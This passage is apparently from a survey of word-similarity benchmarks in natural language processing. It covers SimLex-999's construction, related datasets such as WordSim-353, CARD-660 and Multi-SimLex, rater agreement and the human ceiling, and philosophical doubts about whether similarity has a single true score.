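Hill and colleagues took 900 of their pairs from the Florida collection of free associations. These pairs are all related to some degree, since at least one person had given the second word in response to the first, but they range from near-synonyms to words with almost nothing in common. For the remaining 99, they shuffled the words of the 900 pairs into new combinations and discarded any that appeared in the collection. They kept only words that the association experimenters had used as cues, so if a pair was missing from the collection, people had been asked about both words and nobody had linked them.

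Nine in ten pairs in *SimLex-999* are related, so an embedding gains little on this benchmark from telling related pairs from unrelated ones. To order the related pairs correctly, it has to score *student–pupil* (rated 9.40) far above *smart–dumb* (0.60), although people readily produce one word of either pair in response to the other. It also has to give *attention–awareness* (8.73) a high score, although only about one person in a hundred made that association.

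The list has 666 pairs of nouns, 222 of verbs and 111 of adjectives. Hill and colleagues excluded mixed pairs such as *white–rabbit* because they thought people would find it hard to say how similar an adjective is to a noun. They also excluded words whose most common part of speech accounts for less than 75% of their uses in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts. With a word like *run*, a rater might otherwise think of the noun while the embedding mostly reflects the verb.

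*SimLex-999* also balances its pairs by concreteness, the degree to which a word refers to something one can perceive. Earlier lists consist mostly of concrete nouns. The words in MEN, for example, come from the labels in a collection of images. But most words are abstract, and 72% of the nouns and verbs in the British National Corpus are more abstract than *war* by the ratings in the Florida collection. Half of the pairs in *SimLex-999* therefore start with a concrete word and half with an abstract one. Within each half, the two words are close in concreteness in some pairs and further apart in others.

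In their instructions, Hill and colleagues explained similarity through synonyms, contrasted it with association, and left the rest to the raters' intuition. They decided against a formal definition, which would probably have needed separate clauses for objects, actions and qualities. To check that raters had understood, they then asked them to pick the most similar of three related pairs, such as *bread–butter*, *bread–toast* and *stale–bread*. Raters answered more of these questions before rating the first adjectives and the first verbs. Only six of the 500 raters got any wrong.

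Each person rated 119 pairs by moving a slider from 0 to 6. The pairs appeared in groups of six or seven because people compare the pairs on a page with each other, which would have been tiring on long pages. The last pair of each group reappeared as the first pair of the next, and raters had to give it the same score before continuing, which helped keep the scale steady between pages. Hill and colleagues then dropped the least consistent raters, averaged at least 36 ratings for each pair, and rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 10.

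About nine out of ten pairs in *SimLex-999* are related, whereas two words picked at random from a dictionary are almost certainly unrelated. The list is therefore a good test of one particular weakness, but less good for showing how an embedding arranges the vocabulary in general. Vulić and colleagues add that it contains only very common words and doesn't represent verbs well.

### The same pairs with new instructions

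To test whether the instructions worked, Hill and colleagues recruited another 100 people to rate the WordSim-353 pairs with the instructions and sliders of *SimLex-999*. The average rating fell from 5.91 to 4.07. The new ranking correlated with the old one at ρ = 0.76 overall and 0.73 on the similarity subset, but only 0.37 on the relatedness subset (0.38 in their text). So the new instructions changed the order most among pairs that are related but not similar, as they should have.

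They probably swapped the names of the two subsets by mistake in their analysis. They write that the drop in ratings was "far more pronounced" on the similarity subset than on the relatedness subset. But in the next sentence they conclude that related but dissimilar pairs were an important reason for the lower average, which requires the ratings of those pairs to have dropped a lot. The 2014 preprint by Hill and colleagues has the same wording.

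The correlations can't settle this, because a correlation stays the same if every rating falls by the same amount. But the ratings of pairs that are in both WordSim-353 and SimLex-999 support the conclusion. *Coast–shore*, which is similar, is rated 9.10 in WordSim-353 and 9.00 in SimLex-999. *Closet–clothes*, which is related but hardly similar, drops from 8.00 to 1.96.

The experiment changed the raters and the rating method as well as the wording. The original raters typed numbers into a table and could give fractions. The new raters, recruited online, moved a slider that started at 0, which may have lowered their ratings. These differences could explain part of the lower average, but they don't obviously explain why the order changed so much more on one subset than on the other.

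Kliegr and Zamazal (2018), in *Measuring semantic similarity by Word INterchangeability*, published ratings that allow a cleaner comparison. They had online workers rate the WordSim-353 pairs again with the original instructions, and they collected another set of ratings with explicit instructions to rate similarity. They also had Czech speakers rate a translation of *SimLex-999* with the WordSim-353 instructions, which changed the question but kept the newer pairs.

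The overall correlation of 0.76 is high for two rankings meant to reflect different notions, though lower than the 0.95 or more that repeated surveys gave for Miller and Charles's easier list. Many pairs get about the same score under either instruction. For example, *king–cabbage* is neither similar nor related, and *car–automobile* is both.

An embedding that reproduced the old WordSim-353 ranking perfectly, including *cup–coffee* above *train–car*, would score 0.76 against the new similarity ratings of the same pairs. Anyone who saw only that score would probably think the embedding was an excellent measure of similarity. Rewriting the instructions therefore solves only part of the problem, and the list also needs enough pairs whose similarity and relatedness differ.

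*SimLex-999* has both, and the embeddings of the time did much worse on it. Word2vec, trained on about a billion words of Wikipedia, scored 0.655 on WordSim-353, 0.699 on MEN and 0.414 on *SimLex-999*. Hill and colleagues regarded the low scores as one of the list's main strengths because they left room for improvement, and later systems have scored much higher. The lists also differ in their verbs, adjectives and abstract words, so the gap does not measure how much relatedness alone lowers word2vec's score. Hill and colleagues' separate test on the most strongly associated pairs is better evidence of that effect.

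### Synonyms, parts and opposites

WordNet records a specific relation, such as synonymy or part and whole, for 382 of the 999 pairs. Hill and colleagues averaged the ratings for each relation and compared these averages with the strength of free association, also on a scale from 0 to 10. An association score of 3 means about 30% of people gave the second word in response to the first.

| Relation in WordNet | Illustration | Average similarity | Average free association |
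|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | *car–automobile* | 7.70 | 1.57 |
| Hypernym, one step up | *canine–dog* | 6.62 | 1.06 |
| Hypernym, two steps up | *carnivore–dog* | 6.19 | 0.67 |
| Hypernym, five steps up | *vertebrate–dog* | 3.76 | 0.14 |
| Cohyponyms | *dog–cat* | 4.94 | 0.82 |
| Part and whole | *blade–knife* | 3.93 | 0.89 |
| Antonyms | *good–evil* | 1.72 | 2.99 |

People rate a word and its hypernym as less similar the more steps separate them, as the taxonomic account of similarity predicts. The exception is that ratings for three and four steps are almost equal (5.73 and 5.77). Association also weakens with distance, so these pairs do little to distinguish similarity from association.

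Antonyms separate similarity from association the most, because they have the strongest associations of any relation in the table and by far the lowest similarity ratings. An embedding that places opposites close together will therefore make large errors on them, which greatly lower ρ.

The middle of the table is harder to interpret. Ranking all the pairs in a single list makes sense only if people can compare a pair such as dog and cat with a pair such as knife and blade. Hill and colleagues considered building a separate test for each relation but decided against it, partly because any one relation holds between very few words, while people can rate the similarity of any two words. Avraham and Goldberg later proposed a redesign in which raters compare only pairs with the same relation.

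Whether antonyms are rated as similar seems to depend on the instructions. *Smart–stupid* scores 5.81 on WordSim-353, while *smart–dumb* scores 0.60 on SimLex-999. *Stupid* and *dumb* mean nearly the same thing, so the words themselves are unlikely to explain a gap of more than five points. WordSim-353 raters were told to treat antonyms as similar, though one still gave *smart–stupid* a 0. SimLex-999 raters had learned to think of similarity as closeness to synonymy, which makes it natural to put words with opposite meanings at the bottom of the scale.

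The low scores for antonyms are partly a convention, and someone who counts shared features could call *smart* and *stupid* similar. Kliegr and Zamazal argued for this view in *Antonyms are similar* and collected ratings of how interchangeable two words are. For example, replacing *cold* with *hot* in "the soup is cold" reverses the meaning but still leaves a sensible sentence.

Which convention is more useful depends on the task. A program that books restaurants must not confuse *cheap* with *expensive*, so the SimLex-999 convention suits it. A program that sorts news articles by topic can treat *profit* and *loss* as equivalent, since both suggest business news, so the WordSim-353 convention suits it better. A user who needs to know whether an embedding separates opposites should check how the benchmark's raters scored them before relying on the embedding's score.

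### Adding a thesaurus to an embedding

If embeddings do badly on *SimLex-999* because text alone does not separate synonyms from antonyms, then giving them lists of both should help. Nikola Mrkšić and colleagues did this in 2016 with a method called counter-fitting. It starts from finished vectors and moves them to reduce three penalties. With the distance between two words defined as $d(u,w) = 1 - \cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{w})$, the penalties for a listed pair are

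$$\text{synonyms: } \max(0,\, d(u,w)) \qquad \text{antonyms: } \max(0,\, 1 - d(u,w))$$

Suppose *cheap* and *expensive* have a cosine of 0.7. Their distance is 0.3 and their penalty is 0.7, which reaches zero only when the vectors are at right angles. If *cheap* and *inexpensive* have a cosine of 0.6, their penalty is 0.4, which reaches zero when the vectors point the same way. The third penalty applies when words that were close in the original embedding move apart. It preserves information from the training text about words that are not on the lists.

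Attract-Repel, which the same group published in 2017, also compares each listed pair with other words. It pulls synonyms together until they are clearly closer to each other than to the other words in a small batch, and pushes antonyms apart until they are clearly farther from each other than from the rest. A separate penalty keeps the vectors near their original positions.

Adding information from dictionaries and thesauri greatly raised scores on *SimLex-999*. By 2016, the best embedding learned from running text in one language had reached 0.56, while a system that combined several embeddings with two lexical databases had reached 0.76. In 2018, researchers achieved the highest scores yet on both *SimLex-999* and *SimVerb-3500* by choosing the word lists more carefully.

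These gains support Hill and colleagues' diagnosis. Information about synonyms and antonyms should not help much on a test of relatedness, so a large gain on *SimLex-999* suggests that its raters were judging something that embeddings had not captured from text.

Lists compiled by lexicographers also make the scores harder to interpret. A high score for word2vec reflects what it learned about meaning from raw text, but a high score for a counter-fitted embedding is partly due to the lists, which may include some of the benchmark's pairs. WordNet records relations, including synonymy and antonymy, between the words in more than a third of the *SimLex-999* pairs, so a program that uses it may receive direct information about pairs it is later tested on. A fair comparison would need to report how the embedding does on pairs that are missing from the lists.

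Still, better scores of this kind may be meaningful. Vulić and colleagues cite work in which separating similarity from relatedness improved programs that track what a user wants in a conversation, and programs that replace difficult words with simpler ones. In both tasks, confusing a word with its opposite causes serious errors.

### More verbs and more languages

Later benchmarks mostly kept *SimLex-999*'s rating question but changed the word pairs. *SimVerb-3500* has nearly sixteen times as many verb pairs as *SimLex-999*. Its verbs were chosen from VerbNet, a database that sorts English verbs into classes by meaning and grammar, to cover many kinds of action.

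For the English part of *Multi-SimLex*, Vulić and colleagues combined all 999 *SimLex-999* pairs with pairs from several other lists, including 244 from *SimVerb-3500* and 67 from a list of rare words. They also added 123 pairs of adverbs, such as *softly–firmly*, which no earlier similarity benchmark had included. Raters then scored every pair afresh from 0 to 6, where 6 meant perfect synonymy. About half of the pairs averaged less than 1. Vulić and colleagues did not try to even out the scores, because most words in ordinary language also have little or nothing to do with each other.

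Raters could consult dictionaries, thesauri and WordNet, which probably helped with unfamiliar words. But if raters consulted WordNet and an embedding was also trained with it, the embedding's similarity scores may match the ratings partly because both draw on the same source.

Translators then put the 1,888 pairs into eleven other languages, and native speakers of each language rated them with the same instructions. This is close to an experiment that changes only the words. The rankings for any two languages correlated at more than 0.6, but some word pairs received very different scores across languages.

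| English pair | English | Spanish | Kiswahili | Welsh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *vanish–disappear* | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| *woman–wife* | 0.9 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| *large–big* | 5.9 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| *sunset–evening* | 1.6 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| *bank–seat* | 0.0 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Some of these differences come from the languages themselves. Spanish *banco* can mean a bank or a bench, so Spanish speakers found it similar to *asiento*, a seat. Others come from a rule that translators could not use the same word for both members of a pair. If a language has only one ordinary word for *large* and *big*, the translator has to find a second word that is more distant in meaning. Vulić and colleagues suggest that this is why the pair scores lower outside English. The *woman–wife* scores may reflect culture, or that some languages have no separate word for a wife.

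People also used the scale differently. Only 18% of the French pairs averaged below 1, compared with 61% of the Kiswahili ones. This doesn't affect tests of a French embedding against French ratings, because ρ depends only on the order of the pairs. Changes in the order are more serious. In 2018, Barzegar and colleagues translated *SimLex-999* and WordSim-353 into eleven languages without collecting new ratings. On such a Spanish list, *banco–asiento* would keep the English score for *bank–seat*, and an embedding that had correctly learned that a *banco* can be a bench would score lower.

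## How far human raters agree, and what their disagreement means

A gold-standard score is an average, so it can hide a lot of disagreement. *Tiger–cat* scores 7.35 in WordSim-353, but its thirteen raters gave it scores from 5 to 9. In *A critique of word similarity* (2016), Batchkarov, Kober and colleagues use this example to argue that raters agree too little for their averages to serve as a gold standard.

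One study counts disagreements in WordSim-353 and MEN, the two benchmarks for which it had individual ratings. In WordSim-353, 535 of the 5,189 ratings, about one in ten, were more than two points from the pair's average. For MEN, the study compares the ratings of two of the benchmark's creators, who each rated all 3,000 pairs on a seven-point scale. Their ratings differed by more than two points on 313 pairs, and on some by six points, the largest possible difference.

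The WordSim-353 count may be too low. Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019), in *Metrology for AI*, report that the ratings for an average pair have a standard deviation of 1.7 points. If those ratings follow a bell curve, about a quarter of them are more than two points from their average.

Researchers usually summarise agreement as the average Spearman correlation between pairs of raters. Hill and colleagues calculated 0.61 for WordSim-353 and 0.67 for *SimLex-999*, and the two researchers who built MEN had a correlation of 0.68 with each other. *SimVerb-3500* first reported 0.84. Pilehvar, Kartsaklis and colleagues (2018) write in *CARD-660* that they could not reproduce that figure, and that when they asked the SimVerb-3500 team, they learned it had been miscalculated and should be 0.61.

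Agreement also varies with the kind of word. In *SimLex-999* it was 0.79 for adjectives, 0.72 for verbs and 0.61 for nouns. Hill and colleagues suggest that adjectives are easier to rate because many of the pairs lie on a single scale, such as temperature. They were more surprised that people agreed more on abstract words (0.70) than on concrete ones (0.61), since psychologists generally find that people process concrete words more easily.

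### Comparing word similarity with other labelling tasks

Whether 0.61 is low depends on what one compares it with. Batchkarov and colleagues compared it with tasks in which people sort texts into categories, such as favourable and unfavourable reviews. Researchers usually measure agreement on those tasks with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

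$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the two people agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Suppose two people sort 100 word pairs into "similar" and "dissimilar", each calls 60 of them similar, and they agree on 80. By chance they would agree on a share of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.58. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

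Kappa measures agreement on categories, so Batchkarov and colleagues divided the rating scales into two to five equal bins. Average kappa for WordSim-353 and MEN ranged from 0.21 to 0.62, depending mainly on the number of bins. For other tasks, they cite kappas of 0.91 for sorting opinions into two classes, 0.84 for sorting medical texts into five classes, 0.8 for labelling turns of conversation with 42 labels, and 0.7 for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

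Much of the apparent gap comes from the binning. With two bins split at 5, ratings of 4.9 and 5.1 for the same pair count as disagreement, while ratings of 5.1 and 10 count as agreement. With more bins, a difference of one bin counts as much as a difference between opposite ends of the scale. Batchkarov and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the number of bins is arbitrary and that kappa falls as more bins are used.

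An approximate calculation gives an idea of how much the conversion costs. If two people's ratings follow bell curves and correlate at *r*, and we split each person's ratings in the middle into high and low, kappa comes out as

$$\kappa = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin r$$

For *r* = 0.61 this is about 0.42. For *r* = 0.90 it is about 0.71, so two people who ordered the word pairs almost identically would barely reach the level of the sentence task. Real ratings don't follow a normal distribution, and Batchkarov and colleagues split the scale at its midpoint rather than at the median rating, but the loss should be about this large. A weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, would have been fairer.

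The comparison has some value, because people can agree well on 42 labels when each label has a definition, and the WordSim-353 raters had no definition of a score such as 6. But the kappa figures are poor evidence of how much worse people are at judging similarity. The counts of ratings two or more points apart are better evidence that individuals differ.

### Why an average can be reliable when individuals disagree

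An embedding is not tested against individuals, however. It is the average that has to be steady, and averages are much steadier than the ratings behind them, because one person's overly high rating tends to cancel another's overly low one. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates by how much. If two raters correlate at *r* on average, the reliability of the average of *k* raters is

$$R_k = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

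which is the correlation one would expect between this average and the average of another *k* raters of the same kind.

For WordSim-353, with *r* = 0.61 and 13 raters, the formula gives 7.93/8.32, or about 0.95. For SimLex-999, with *r* = 0.67 and the minimum of 36 raters per pair, it gives 24.12/24.45, or about 0.99. These results are approximate because the formula assumes that raters are interchangeable and make independent errors, and because it was derived for ordinary correlations, not rank correlations.

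Makers of benchmarks often choose the number of raters by a rule of thumb. *SimRelUz* (2022), a benchmark for Uzbek, averages eleven people's scores because earlier research found that more than ten was enough. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the right number depends on how well the raters agree. Ten raters give a reliability of 0.94 if their ratings correlate at 0.61, but only 0.87 if they correlate at 0.40.

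Batchkarov and colleagues are right that individual raters disagree, but this does not mean the average ratings are unstable. Even stable averages may not be valid measures of similarity, because another thirteen people given the same ambiguous instructions might well rate *cup–coffee* above *train–car* again.

### The human ceiling

Many researchers treat agreement between people as the highest score that a program can be expected to reach. On this view, a benchmark is used up once programs get there. Hill and colleagues argued on these grounds that WordSim-353 had little left to measure. The average correlation between two of its raters is 0.611, and in 2012 Huang and colleagues reported 0.713 for an embedding. (The vectors that they later made available scored only 0.623 when Hill and colleagues tested them.)

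But 0.611 is the correlation between one person and another, while 0.713 is the correlation between an embedding and the average of at least thirteen people. Both people's slips and quirks lower the first correlation. Averaging removes most of the slips, so the average is easier to predict. Hill and colleagues therefore also correlated each rater with the average of all the others. The typical rater scored 0.756, which they considered a marginal lead over the embedding. For *SimLex-999*, the correlation is 0.67 between two raters and 0.78 between one rater and the average of the rest.

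The reasoning behind the Spearman–Brown formula predicts the difference. Suppose that all raters share one view of each pair and their ratings differ from it only by independent errors. A single rater should then correlate with the average of twelve others at $\sqrt{r \times R_{12}} = \sqrt{0.61 \times 0.95} \approx 0.76$, which is almost exactly what Hill and colleagues found. On the same assumptions, an embedding that captured the shared view perfectly would correlate with the average of thirteen raters at $\sqrt{0.95}$, or about 0.98. An embedding that scores 0.713 is far below that ceiling.

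Welty and colleagues took four programs that estimate relatedness and scored each against the average ratings in WordSim-353 and against one rater at a time.

| Program | Against the average of all raters | Against single raters, on average |
|---|---|---|
| ESA | 0.739 | 0.498 |
| TSA | 0.784 | 0.519 |
| CLEAR | 0.810 | 0.544 |
| CLEAR+TSA | 0.841 | 0.562 |

All four exceed 0.611 in the middle column, but none does in the last column, which compares like with like. The last column may be slightly inaccurate. Welty and colleagues write that thirteen people rated all 353 pairs, whereas Gabrilovich describes two separate panels and warns that rater 1 in one panel may not be the same person as rater 1 in the other. Joining the two sets of columns may therefore treat two people as one.

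Three of these programs also beat 0.756, the fairer figure, so they predict the panel's average better than a typical member of the panel does. This is less impressive than it sounds, because any one person's ratings reflect lapses of attention and private associations that we wouldn't expect a program to share. A better test of whether a program matches people as a group is to compare it with a second group of people. When Welty and colleagues collected new ratings, the new averages correlated with the old ones at 0.87.

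A program can correlate more strongly with a single rater than two raters correlate with each other. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) use simulations to argue this in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. Under the simple model above, a program that captured the shared view exactly would correlate with a single WordSim-353 rater at $\sqrt{0.61}$, or 0.78, because only the rater's scores would contain errors.

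For Rubenstein and Goodenough's 65 pairs, 0.85 is the students' agreement with their own earlier ratings. Hill and colleagues mistake it for the agreement between annotators, cite it as a ceiling, and note that a program had reached 0.86.

### Rating WordSim-353 again

Welty and colleagues argue that researchers should treat a benchmark as an instrument, like a thermometer, and report how precise it is. Researchers routinely report that one program beats another on a benchmark without asking whether the benchmark is precise enough to detect the difference between them.

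Fifty people on Mechanical Turk rated the WordSim-353 pairs again, using the original guidelines. Each pair received thirteen ratings, as before. Agreement was 0.59 for both the old and new ratings, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for numerical scales and any number of raters. It fell to 0.52 in a further repetition.

The correlation of 0.87 between the old and new averages is high but below the 0.95 predicted by the Spearman–Brown formula. The formula assumes a second panel drawn from the same population, and here the people, the setting and the year had all changed. The average for *Arafat–peace* dropped from 6.73 to 1.19. Yasser Arafat shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1994 and died in 2004, so the link may have meant little to people rating the pair in the late 2010s. For *Maradona–football*, the standard deviation rose from 1.13 to 3.56, presumably because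 some of the new raters knew who Maradona was and others did not. Ratings for ordinary words changed less. *King–cabbage* stayed at 0.23, and *situation–conclusion* moved from 4.81 to 4.80.

In Hill and colleagues' experiment with new instructions, the new ranking of the WordSim-353 pairs correlated with the old one at 0.76. The repetition with new raters and the old instructions gave a correlation of 0.87, so part of the drop to 0.76 would probably have happened under the old instructions too.

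To find the smallest difference in score that means anything, Welty and colleagues showed people two word pairs at a time and asked which was the more similar, or whether they were equally so. Four in five said that *computer–keyboard* and *planet–sun* were equally similar, although their WordSim-353 scores differ by 0.4. By contrast, 92% put *baseball–season* above *media–gain*, which is 3.09 points lower. The choices matched the benchmark's order 95% of the time only when the scores were at least 1.8 points apart. Of the 61,425 comparisons that one can make between pairs in the list, 46% involve a smaller gap than that. (Welty and colleagues write that less than half are above the threshold, but their own count of 33,359 is 54%.)

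Welty and colleagues go too far in concluding that the rank order is nearly meaningless and that any improvement of one program over another is accidental. Raters can't reliably distinguish word pairs next to each other in the ranking, but swapping those pairs hardly changes ρ. The four programs also finished in the same order on the original ratings and on both repetitions. Welty and colleagues did find no significant difference between the programs' scores against single raters, but their test assumed that each program was scored against a different group of raters. All four were scored against the same raters, and a test that took this into account would have been more sensitive.

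Their results show that a program's score depends heavily on who did the rating. ESA scored 0.739 on the original ratings, 0.643 on the first repetition and 0.563 on the next. The best program on the last set of ratings, at 0.670, scored lower than the worst program on the original set. It is therefore reasonable to compare programs on the same ratings, but a program's score on one set is a poor guide to its score on another.

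### Rare words

Raters can only judge a pair if they know both words, which makes the Rare Words benchmark hard to rate. Its makers asked people on Mechanical Turk whether they knew each word, and collected up to ten scores per pair. Pilehvar and colleagues doubt that this was enough. *Tricolour–flag* scores 5.80 out of 10, while *tricolor–flag*, the same pair in American spelling, scores 0.71. *Bluejacket–submariner* scores 0.43, although a bluejacket is a sailor and a submariner is a kind of sailor. *Decomposition–algebra* scores 0.75, probably because raters knew the word *decomposition* but not its use in mathematics.

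Pilehvar and colleagues put the average correlation between two raters at about 0.40. They call this a rough calculation, because the published file doesn't identify the raters, some word pairs have as few as seven scores, and the dataset's makers had already removed scores far from each pair's average.

Carelessness and ignorance may not explain all of the gap between the agreement of 0.40 in Rare Words and 0.61 in *SimVerb-3500*. The variance of the ratings for a pair averages 6.34 in Rare Words and 5.64 in *SimVerb-3500*, so raters differ by similar amounts in both. But every Rare Words pair is related according to WordNet, and about 72% of the scores are in the upper half of the scale. When pairs are this close in similarity, the same variation in ratings changes their ranking more and lowers the correlation.

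Many embeddings score above 0.40 on Rare Words, and the best program that Pilehvar and colleagues tested reached 0.62. They conclude that there is little room left for meaningful experiments. This repeats the earlier uneven comparison, because it sets the agreement between two individual raters against an embedding's agreement with an average rating. If two raters correlate at 0.40, one rater should correlate with the average of nine others at about 0.59, and a perfect embedding should reach about 0.93, so there is still room for improvement in principle. But averaging can't correct the ratings for pairs like *bluejacket–submariner*, because if most raters don't know a word, the average consistently reflects their guesses.

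*CARD-660*, a list of 660 pairs with rare words, is the attempt by Pilehvar and colleagues to do better. Eight people with doctorates in computational linguistics or related fields, or studying for one, scored every pair, and they could look words up. Each point on the scale from 0 to 4 had a definition and an example:

| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Synonyms | *car–automobile* |
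| 3 | Similar, with slight differences | *car–truck* |
| 2 | Closely related but not similar | *car–driver* |
| 1 | Same domain or slight relation | *car–tarmac* |
| 0 | Completely unrelated | *car–sky* |

The correlation between any two of these raters averaged 0.81. Each rater then rescored the pairs on which their score was at least a point away from the average of the other seven, and could keep the original score if they still thought it right. Raters rescored an average of 13.8% of the pairs, and the average correlation rose to 0.89.

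The figure of 0.81 is the better measure of agreement, since by the end the raters knew where they differed from their colleagues. It is still far higher than the agreement for any of the crowdsourced lists. This must be partly due to the pairs, which one of the makers chose so that the scores would spread evenly over the scale, and partly to the definitions. A rater unsure whether *car* and *driver* deserve a high score for being related could look up the answer. Untrained people differ on this question, and settling it by convention makes the scores more consistent but no more natural.

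Expertise does not guarantee agreement. *tESA*, a study of relatedness between medical terms, lists agreement figures for several medical benchmarks, using a coefficient that is 1 when raters give identical scores. Medical residents reached only 0.47 for similarity and 0.50 for relatedness, on scales from 0 to 1,600. On a set of 29 pairs rated from 1 to 10, physicians reached 0.68 and medical coders 0.78.

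### How the rating scale affects the ratings

Some disagreement comes from the scale rather than the words. Friedman and Amoo (1999), in *Rating the Rating Scales*, review research on how the design of a scale changes people's answers. In one study, German adults rated how successful they had been in life. On a scale from 0 to 10, 34% chose a number from 0 to 5. On a scale from −5 to 5 with the same labels at the ends, only 13% chose an equivalent number, from −5 to 0. People apparently took 0 to mean a lack of success and −5 to mean failure.

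People also avoid the ends of a scale when the labels there are extreme, favour the options on the left, and let earlier questions influence their later answers. If the scale has no "don't know" option, people with no opinion mostly choose something near the middle. A scale with more points than people can use makes the ratings more varied but no more precise.

The evidence comes from surveys of opinions and products, so it is uncertain how far it applies to word pairs, but there are some signs that it does. Batchkarov and colleagues noticed that the two MEN raters' scores clustered as if the raters were using three of the scale's seven points. The labels at the ends of WordSim-353's scale are also extreme.

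A bias is damaging when it affects some pairs more than others, because it changes how the pairs rank. If raters give unfamiliar words middling scores, pairs of rare words will look moderately similar whatever they mean. Welty and colleagues suggest that a rater who has just seen *professor–botanist* may score *professor–cucumber* differently from one who has just seen *money–laundering*. If all raters saw the questions in the same order, they would share the same bias, and averaging their scores would not remove it.

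When different people rate different pairs, differences in how they use the scale can also distort the ranking of the pairs. To prepare for this, Hill and colleagues included the same 20 pairs in the 119 that each of their 500 raters scored. On these 20 pairs, 32 raters averaged more than a point above or below the rest. Hill and colleagues compensated by moving all of those raters' scores by one point, except scores already at the end of the scale, and agreement rose slightly.

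Avraham and Goldberg (2016), in *Improving Reliability of Word Similarity Evaluation by Redesigning Annotation Task*, cite Friedman and Amoo as a reason to have people rank word pairs instead of rating them. They also object that ranking pairs by average score ignores how many raters agree on the order. If 90% of raters put *singer–performer* above *singer–person*, an embedding that reverses the two is clearly wrong. But if only 51% put *singer–musician* above *singer–performer*, reversing them is hardly a mistake.

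### Removing the raters who disagree

After adjusting the scores, Hill and colleagues excluded 99 of their 500 raters. They dropped raters whose average correlation with the others was more than one standard deviation below the norm, the 50 whose removal raised agreement the most, and the six who had answered a test question wrongly. At least 93 of the 99 were therefore excluded only because they disagreed with other raters.

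Rules of this kind help identify people on Mechanical Turk who move the sliders at random to get paid sooner, because random answers correlate poorly with everyone else's. The test questions alone wouldn't do this, because a careless rater could pass them. But the answers of a careful rater with an unusual idea of similarity would also correlate poorly, so the rules can't separate careful raters like this from careless ones.

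The rules would also have excluded many people even if all 500 had been careful. In any group whose scores follow a bell curve, about 16% fall more than one standard deviation below the average, and a rule that removes the worst tenth does so however careful the raters are. Avraham and Goldberg used the one-standard-deviation rule on their Hebrew raters and excluded 17.8%, close to the 16% expected from a bell curve. The share of excluded raters therefore doesn't show how many did the job badly. *CoSimLex* (2019), which collects similarity ratings for words in context, also removed raters whose ratings correlated very poorly with the average.

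Removing raters who disagree with the others automatically raises agreement, so the remaining agreement is weak evidence that people share a notion of similarity. Hill and colleagues describe their agreement figure of 0.67 as the average "between the ratings of all respondents", which could mean all 500 or the 401 left after the removals. If it means the 401, the figure somewhat overstates how well the original 500 agreed.

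Other evidence also supports Hill and colleagues. Most of their raters left a comment at the end, and 78% of the comments described the task as clear, easy or something similar. The raters had only a short explanation and a few examples, and their list included many difficult pairs, but they still agreed better than the WordSim-353 panel. People may find a task clear and still understand it differently, which is probably true of those who rate *knife–fork* high and those who rate it low. But the comments count against the idea that asking people for similarity ratings is simply confusing.

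### Error or a different understanding

How much the disagreement matters depends on where it comes from. Plank (2022) points out in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation* that dataset builders usually treat variation between raters as noise to be minimised, which assumes that each item has one correct answer.

Asking people to rate the same word pairs twice can help distinguish mistakes from real differences between raters. If someone gives *cup–coffee* a 3 one week and a 9 two weeks later, at least one of the ratings is a mistake. If one person gives it a 3 both times and another gives it a 9 both times, they understand the question or the words differently. *Consistency is Key* (2023) therefore recommends measuring both how well raters agree with each other and how well they agree with themselves. It finds that researchers in natural language processing hardly ever report the second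 measure, though it is common in fields such as physiotherapy.

Word-similarity benchmarks rarely report how consistently a rater scores the same pair on different occasions. Rubenstein and Goodenough did, and found a correlation of 0.85. WordSim-353 repeats only one pair, *money–cash*, which is too little to measure consistency. *SimLex-999* repeats pairs from page to page, but these can't measure it either, because raters had to give them the same score again.

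The best evidence that disagreement between raters reflects error comes from CARD-660. When its raters rechecked their outlying scores, most of the disagreements came from misreading a word, missing one of its meanings or leaving out a score. But these raters were experts scoring rare words on a scale with every point defined, so there was less for them to interpret differently.

WordSim-353 offers some evidence that disagreement comes from the words themselves. Ratings for *precedent–antecedent* run from 0 to 9.5, and both extremes seem unlikely to be slips of attention. One rater may have thought of legal precedents and the other of things that come before. A few pairs also had exactly the same spread of ratings in the new panel as in the old one, such as *precedent–information*, with a standard deviation of 2.57 both times. But across the whole list, the correlation between a pair's spread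 in one panel and its spread in the other was only 0.26. Thirteen ratings give a rough estimate of spread, which lowers the correlation, but one would still expect a stronger one if most disagreement came from the words.

Raters probably disagree both because they make slips and because they hold different opinions about a pair. Averaging over more raters cancels out the slips but doesn't resolve the difference of opinion. If half of all people would give *cup–coffee* a 2 and the other half a 9, the average settles at 5.5 as more people rate it, even though nobody would choose that score. A second large panel would also average 5.5, so the score would count as highly reliable.

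## Whether a pair of words has one true similarity score

Some critics think no pair of words has a single true similarity score, because how similar two things are depends on why one compares them. If they are right, adding raters can't determine a true score, and a benchmark would have a problem even if all its raters agreed.

The objection could mean that a similarity score depends on a purpose, as a journey time depends on the means of transport. A benchmark could then still work if its makers stated the purpose. Or the objection could mean that similarity is too indefinite to measure. Most of the critics' arguments show only the first claim, though some critics write as if they had shown the second.

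### Goodman's case against similarity

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman called similarity an impostor in a 1972 essay, later published in French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (2020). He argued that calling any two things similar means almost nothing until one specifies in what respect.

An obvious way to measure similarity is to count shared properties, so that a cup is more similar to a mug than to a lorry because it shares more properties with the mug. Counting avoids the problems of two simpler definitions. If one shared property were enough, everything would be similar to everything else, because any two things share some property, and if all properties had to be shared, no two things would be similar.

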